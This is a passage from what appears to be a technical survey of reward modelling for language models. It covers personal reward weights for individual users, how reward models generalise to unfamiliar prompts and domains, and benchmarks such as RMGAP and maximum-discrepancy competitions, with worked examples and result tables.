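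Developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons of replies and learn one reward. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. A model that always gives the more popular reply gives 49% of people the reply they like less. They propose a reward that is a weighted sum of shared features, with separate weights for each person. A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made it. For a new person, the learner keeps the network fixed and estimates only the weights, whereas some meta-learning methods adjust a whole network for each new task. The weights are a short list of numbers, and the calculation can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

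Two other groups proposed almost the same design at about the same time. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also choose which pair of replies to show a new person, picking the one for which the prediction could change most across the weights that are still plausible.

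The labels that identify each person matter during training. Barreto and colleagues also learned features from the same comparisons without these labels, then fitted weights for each new person as before. This did no better than a single reward for everyone, which suggests that the features did not capture how people differ.

### More people or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that resembles the earlier formula for dividing a budget between tasks and examples. With *n* people, *m* comparisons from each and *g* = ln(2/δ), a given model's average loss on the training data differs from its true average loss by at most

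$$\frac{1}{3n}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,n\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}+\sigma_b^2\right)}\right]$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss runs from 0 to 1. Its variance within one person's comparisons is σ<sub>w</sub>², and the variance of its average between people is σ<sub>b</sub>². Suppose these are 0.04 and 0.01, and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 people who each make one comparison, the limit is 0.02. With 10 people who each make 100, it is 0.27, and unlimited comparisons from the same 10 people would barely reduce it.

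For a fixed total, the bound is therefore lowest with one comparison per person. But it only covers how well the training loss predicts the loss on new people, not whether the data can reveal how people differ. Suppose half the population always prefers long replies and the other half always prefers short ones. Single answers from different people would look the same as answers from a population where everyone chooses between long and short at random with equal probability. Two answers from each person would distinguish the two cases. Learning personal rewards therefore requires at least some people to answer repeatedly. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' experiment, where two comparisons for each of 50 rewards were too few, is consistent with this.

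Two sets of experiments show the benefit of learning from more people before adapting to new ones. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Accuracy for 500 new users rose with the number of people in the training data. Tran and colleagues learned patterns from one group, fixed them, and fitted only the weights of new people. Increasing the first group from 8 people to 128 raised the correlation in the new people's unvisited states by about 0.15. But when they fitted everyone together, with 500 RecSim decisions per person, the correlation was 0.78 with either 8 or 128 people. Eight people may have been enough to find patterns that suited those eight but not other people.

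Bose and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users who score replies with mixtures of ten reward models. In the other two, real people compared summaries of Reddit posts or, in PRISM, replies in their own conversations. The table gives the accuracy for new people.

| Dataset | Earlier people | Comparisons from each | Comparisons from a new person | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
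|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 150 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

On the Reddit data, 50 more comparisons from each earlier person helped the single reward much more than they helped LoRe, so the advantage of personal weights shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4. The PRISM result is the most surprising, because accuracy was 10 points higher than with a single reward even though four comparisons reveal little about anyone. Part of that gain may come from better shared rewards instead of the personal weights, which could be tested by giving every new person the same average weights.

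More comparisons from the new person also steadily raised LoRe's accuracy on all three datasets. Barreto and colleagues' model predicted about 70% of a new simulated user's choices correctly after 10 comparisons. It adapted well with 30, and further comparisons added little. Two older language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same 10 comparisons in their input. Shenfeld and colleagues report that with questions chosen for each person, five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model and 10 to 20 to estimate the weights. In their test with real people, participants preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

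A new person may not need to compare replies if they have already written enough. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks possible replies using only a profile of the user's earlier content. The test, on three datasets with recurring users, measured how much the chosen reply overlapped with a reference text. The ranker matched variational preference learning (VPL), which turns a person's comparisons into a short code that the reward network takes as input. The best method that used comparisons scored only about 0.005 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1.

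### What happens to unusual people

Shared patterns work well for people whose preferences are mixtures of other people's. Someone with unusual preferences may not fit any mixture, and the learner may then assign them a more common preference or none at all.

Suppose a model can represent only one pattern of preferences. Ninety-five people care only about how detailed a reply is, with a strength of 1 for or against. The other five care only about formality, with a strength of 4. A least-squares fit keeps the pattern with the larger total squared strength, which is detail, at 95 to 80. The model then predicts that the five have no preference, although they feel more strongly than anyone else. A second pattern would fix this, but it improves the average fit less as the number of people who care only about detail grows, so a designer has less reason to add it.

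Restrictions on the weights can also leave some people's preferences impossible to represent. In LoRe, a person's weights can't be negative, so if all the shared rewards favour detailed replies, no set of weights can represent someone who dislikes detail. Barreto et al. and Shenfeld et al. allow negative weights, which avoids this problem.

The available evidence suggests that personal weights reduce the pull towards the majority, at least on average. In PersonalLLM, LoRe beat the single reward by 6.9 points for new users when preferences were very diverse, but by only 3.0 when they were nearly uniform. Two other personalised methods, VPL and PAL, did about as well as the single reward for new users when preferences were very diverse, with VPL scoring 86.5%. PAL represents each user by an ideal point and scores replies by their distance from it. On PRISM, it was right 70.8% of the time for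 users in its training data but only 59.0% for new users, which was worse than the single reward.

Barreto and colleagues came closest to testing an unusual person directly. They used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for people, learned features from all but one, and then adapted to the one left out using 50 comparisons. Their method matched or significantly beat the single reward in most cases. But each stand-in had learned from many people's pooled preferences, so the stand-ins tended to agree. The researchers removed every example on which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. They expect real individuals to differ more, and conjecture that this would increase the benefit of personal weights. However, the shared features might also not fit some of those individuals.

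Average accuracy can hide poor results for a few people. A model that is right 95% of the time for 95 people and 45% of the time for five others averages 92.5%, close to LoRe's result for very diverse users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which applies meta-learning to personal reward models, examines robustness across users separately from overall performance. Judging the replies a personalised model writes is harder still. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and that such judges tend to favour common preferences over rare ones.

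If a person has given plenty of data, a designer can compare the pooled reward with one learned from that person alone, much as a designer can do for earlier tasks in meta-learning. Four comparisons from a person are too few for this check.

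## Language-model reward models on unfamiliar prompts and preferences

Chatbot users keep writing prompts that weren't in the developers' comparison data. Personal weights can adapt a reward to a new user, but the shared features still have to work for new prompts, subject areas and standards for a good reply.

### Two ways to learn from pairs of replies

Each training example has a prompt and two replies, one of which a person or another language model preferred. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses the standard names for the two replies, "chosen" and "rejected".

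Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. To make a discriminative reward model, they replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the model with the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy. The resulting model scores one reply at a time. A generative reward model still predicts words. It takes an instruction, the prompt and two replies as input, and outputs "A" to indicate that the first reply is better or "B" to indicate that the second is.

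The order of the replies can influence a generative model's answer. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, therefore run each comparison in both orders and define the reward of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{A}\mid x,\,y,\,y_{\text{ref}}) + P(\text{B}\mid x,\,y_{\text{ref}},\,y)}{2}$$

where *y*<sub>ref</sub> is another reply to the same prompt. Suppose a model outputs "A" with probability 0.9 whatever the replies are. The two terms are then 0.9 and 0.1, so every reply gets a reward of 0.5 and the bias towards the first position cancels out.

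### Thousands of tasks or a handful

A task here could be a prompt, a domain such as writing or safety, or a criterion of preference such as brevity. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on about 11,000 maths questions. That is about 11,000 tasks if each prompt is a task, but only one if a task is a domain or a criterion, because every question was about maths and the only criterion was correctness. Other ways of counting fall in between. For example, the developers of the Qwen language models sorted prompts using about 6,600 tags to pick a varied set for annotation (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023).

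The guarantee for random training tasks covers only the kind of task the designer sampled. Thousands of random maths questions can support a claim about the next maths question, but not about poetry. Test results are limited in the same way. If a reward model passed a test in each of four randomly chosen domains, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of domains where it would fail would still be 53%.

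A random split of the comparisons is a weak test because the same prompt can end up in both training and test data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) avoids this by keeping 1,000 prompts entirely out of training. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses 2,000 held-out comparisons from its training dataset as a familiar test and RewardBench 2 as an unfamiliar one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains each reward model on one domain and tests it on all the others, without using any examples from those other domains for training or tuning.

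### More prompts or more replies to each

A person who ranks nine replies to one prompt supplies 36 comparisons, but these comparisons are highly correlated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, collected between four and nine replies per prompt. The reward model overfit when they mixed all the comparisons together at random, so they put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same training batch and averaged their losses. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine replies would have counted six times as much as one with four.

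Hou and colleagues compared the effect of adding more prompts with that of adding more replies per prompt. They sampled solutions to maths questions and labelled each one right or wrong. In one series of experiments they used all 11,000 questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each. In another they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from 1,375. The smallest training set in each series therefore had 55,000 labelled solutions. They then used the reward model trained on each set to pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to problems from a separate test set.

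For the same amount of training data, training on more questions consistently worked better than training on more solutions per question, and the gap was larger when the reward model had 64 solutions to choose from. This agrees with the earlier variance formula. But the labels recorded correctness rather than preference, and all the questions came from one domain.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a language model directly on ranked replies, without first training a reward model. With a budget of 48,000 ranked replies, a small model's outputs scored 53.8 after training on 24,000 prompts with two replies each, and 55.3 after training on 12,000 prompts with four each. But four replies allow six comparisons, so the second dataset had 72,000 comparisons and the first only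 24,000. The result therefore doesn't show that fewer prompts are better when the number of comparisons is fixed. The rankings also came from a reward model rather than from people.

A developer can also generate many replies to a prompt but keep only one pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, paired the best of *N* replies with another chosen at random. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce.

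Whether this saves labels depends on how the person finds the best reply. A knockout tournament among 16 replies takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues write that it needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *N*, or four, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 judgments, compared with 8,192 for the simpler design. A large *N* saves work only if people can pick the best option quickly without comparing pairs, which Pukdee and colleagues think may be possible with images.

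Reward models can also be misled when people choose a favourite from several replies. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed replies and 40% prefer concise ones. If they choose among three detailed replies and one concise one, those who like detail split their votes, so each detailed reply gets 20% and the concise one gets 40%. The standard extension of Bradley-Terry to several options gives the concise reply twice the strength of each detailed one, and so predicts that two thirds of people would prefer it in a direct comparison. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), most simulated annotators favoured replies from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on choices between two replies was correct about 70% of the time. One trained on choices among four was correct less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's replies higher.

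*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparing replies to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing replies to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the replies to each prompt were similar, presumably because comparing two near-identical replies gives little information. But another reward model supplied these labels too, and people may find it hard to compare replies to very different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

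### One domain or several

There is little controlled evidence on how the number of training domains affects generalisation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. This design varies the source dataset but not the number of domains covered.

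Differences in accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the differences that mattered in the test. The study measures this with connectivity, which Pukdee and colleagues define as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here *f* and *g* are any two candidate rewards, and Δ*f* is the difference between the rewards that *f* gives the two options. For the walker, let *f* penalise mud and *g* penalise grass. On muddy grass, both give the same difference between the routes, so the numerator is zero however many comparisons there are. If the test includes dry grass, the denominator is positive and λ is zero. A large dataset for a language model can have the same problem if, say, its longer replies are always more accurate.

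Adding domains can also cause interference. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained generative reward models on three domains and tested them on chat. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains lowered accuracy from the original model's 59.4% to 58.1%, while training a specialist for each domain and then combining them into one model gave 61.0%. These differences are small, but they fit Baxter's warning that treating too many tasks as related can harm learning.

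Hou and colleagues found another limit on transfer when they labelled the individual steps of maths solutions instead of only the final answer. The step labels consistently helped on maths, but they sometimes helped and sometimes hurt on coding and science questions, which had no step labels in training.

None of these experiments varies the number of domains while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. They therefore don't show whether training on 1,000 comparisons from each of ten domains would work better in an eleventh domain than training on 10,000 from a single domain.

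### GRAM on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. Both started from the same language model with eight billion parameters. They were tested on 1,000 other comparisons from that dataset and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has about 3,000 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. HHH-Alignment covers harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

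| Reward model | Familiar test | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Discriminative with regularisation | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

On the familiar test, the basic discriminative model beat the basic generative one by 2.5 points, but on RewardBench it was 5.9 points worse. A designer who used only a random held-out split would have chosen the worse model for new data. The lead on the familiar test is uncertain, since with 1,000 comparisons each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the order also reversed between the two tests when the researchers started from a smaller language model.

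Wang and colleagues suggest that a well-trained language model can easily overfit when it only has to map each reply to a number. A generative model has to process an instruction and two replies together, which makes training harder and may force it to learn something more general. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

GRAM adds two steps to ordinary generative training. Before using any preference labels, it trains the model to write two different replies to each prompt. Then, when training on preferences, it uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. If *z* is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect letter, the loss becomes

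$$L = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} + \varepsilon z$$

with ε = 0.1. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as *z* grows. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option example, this was how one wrong answer could push a reward to infinity. With the second term, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, which happens at *z* = ln 9, or about 2.2. On its own, label smoothing raised the generative model's accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.7 points and lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 0.8, so it can't account for most of GRAM's improvement.

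RewardBench may be only partly unfamiliar. It comes from a different source than the training data, but its domains are common ones that a general preference dataset may well include. The generative model was right 66.8% of the time on the familiar test and 80.0% on RewardBench, so the RewardBench comparisons were easier or had cleaner labels. Only the differences between models on the same test are therefore informative.

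*OpenReward* (2025) found substantial overlap between RewardBench's test cases and the training data of several other reward models.

### Test cases on which two models disagree

When two reward models agree on a test case, it gives no information about which is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore search for the cases on which two models disagree most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then choose the prompt and pair of replies with the largest value of

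$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

where *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the two models' scores. If model A gives the replies 0.9 and 0.3 while model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the discrepancy is 0.8.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks and rewrote them so that the reward models were less likely to have trained on them. Five language models, drawn from a pool of 20, replied to each prompt, giving 10,000 possible comparisons between replies. For each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten reward models, the researchers selected the ten comparisons on which the two models disagreed most, or 450 cases in all. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which reply was better. A reward model scored a win whenever it agreed with the judge and its opponent didn't, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the wins into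 a ranking.

The best reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, in only 24.9%. The Skywork model does much better on RewardBench 2. The ranking changed little when the researchers repeated the competition with different prompts and language models, while rankings from randomly chosen comparisons varied much more.

The competition ranks models on hard cases but can't estimate how often any of them fails, so the 24.9% doesn't mean that the model is wrong about most ordinary comparisons. If two models always choose opposite replies, exactly one agrees with the judge each time, so their agreement rates must average 50% however good they are. The ten models' rates average 49.9%.

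The competition also can't find errors that both models make. If both penalised grass instead of mud, they would agree about every field of dry grass, so the competition wouldn't favour those fields. Rescaling affects the choice too, because one extreme score stretches a model's range and shrinks the differences between its other scores, so the selection depends mostly on the other model's scores.

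To check Claude's judgements, three language-processing researchers evaluated 200 of the pairs, and Claude agreed with their majority 94.5% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude's choices match those of similar experts applying a general standard of quality. But Claude's instructions describe the same standard for every prompt, a balance between information and readability. In one published example, which asked what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, Claude preferred the more comprehensive reply, while a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. Luo and colleagues describe a preference for short replies as a bias when the question needs a deeper explanation, but some users would want the short reply.

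The selected cases may also be useful for training. Further training a reward model on 4,500 of them raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%, although accuracy in one category fell by 5.4 points. The researchers didn't compare this with training on 4,500 random cases, so the gain may have come from the extra data rather than the way they chose it.

### RMGAP and preferences stated in the prompt

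*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when a user asks for something different. The prompt states the preference, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the user's earlier choices.

Zhou and Li filtered existing datasets down to 3,371 candidate prompts covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and the finished benchmark has 1,097 test cases built from them. For each case, language models wrote four replies to the original prompt that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each reply, designed to make that reply the best of the four. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation suitable for a teenagers' safety workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of each new prompt, so every set of four replies has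 12 prompts.

The table shows three of the 24 reward models they tested, along with calculated results for a model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four replies in the same order.

| Reward model | Correct in pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (discriminative) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four replies at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
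| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each reply separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The model that ignores the prompt ranks the right reply first for one of the four preferences. Across all four, it orders 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 of the 12 pairs correctly. It could still be very accurate on an ordinary test set with one standard of quality. RMGAP exposes this error because the same reply has to win under one prompt and lose under another.

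The last column also shows why consistency means little without accuracy. Two language models trained directly on preferences kept the same ranking about as often as the best discriminative model, 56% and 59% of the time, but were right in only about 55% of pairs. The consistency measure is also very strict, since it counts a failure even if only the third and fourth replies swap places, which a user who sees only the top reply wouldn't notice.

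RMGAP's main weakness is that language models wrote both the replies and the prompts that define the right answers. Other language models checked them, and the researchers inspected a random 20% by hand. Some of the 30% error in pairs may come from unclear cases rather than from the reward model, but it is hard to tell how much without knowing how often people would pick the intended reply. Zhou and Li also note that the benchmark covers only English and five features of style, and that they didn't test whether a higher score leads to a better chatbot.

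The 13,164 prompts in RMGAP come from 1,097 original prompts in four domains, so they are not independent tasks. The best discriminative model's accuracy at picking the best of four responses ranged from 42% in reasoning to 56% in chat. Four domains are too few to estimate how much the results would vary across others.

Four reward models appear in the main results of both RMGAP and the disagreement competition.

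| Reward model | Agreement with the judge on disagreements | Correct in RMGAP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 64.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 68.0% |

The two newer Skywork models did worse than the other two in the competition but better in RMGAP, though one of those leads is less than a point. The competition measures how well a model agrees with one general standard, whereas RMGAP tests whether it can change its standard to suit the prompt. A designer has to decide which ability the chatbot needs before using either test to choose a reward model.

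### What pre-training changes

The walker's learner had only her choices as information about mud and grass. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, so it may need only a few comparisons to learn a new preference. After Wang and colleagues trained GRAM on an additional 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000 such comparisons. However, GRAM had already been trained on 400,000 general comparisons.

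Wang and colleagues also tested earlier training data that contained no summaries. They first trained models to write pairs of replies, using 100,000 unlabelled pairs, and then trained each model on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabelled replies used first | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General replies, summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General replies, including summaries | 71.6% |
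| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Even without any summaries, the unlabelled replies raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and including summaries raised it further. This experiment resembles the test suggested earlier for robots, in which a designer leaves out one kind of task to see whether the others help. But summaries were left out only of the added training stage. The original language model had almost certainly seen many summaries already, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the method would work on an entirely new kind of writing.

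Pre-training also affects how much a reward model has left to learn. Pukdee and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal features. This requires estimating a few thousand weights instead of billions, so fewer comparisons are enough. But if the fixed features don't distinguish two things the user cares about, the final layer can't either.

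Finding new test tasks is harder, because a developer can keep prompts out of the preference data but often can't check whether similar prompts were in the pre-training text. Rewriting prompts, as Luo and colleagues did, protects against memorised wording but not against familiar topics. Prompts written after the language model's training ended can't have been in its training data, but they may be similar to prompts that were.

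Using another reward model as the judge adds a problem, because the judge may share the tested model's mistakes. Pukdee and colleagues trained their reward models on top of Llama-3.1-8B and used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to define the correct answers. One of the two judges in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last in the disagreement competition. That result is a reason to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some in which the judge and the tested model agree. The competition used unusually contentious cases, however, so the result doesn't show that the model judges ordinary ones poorly.
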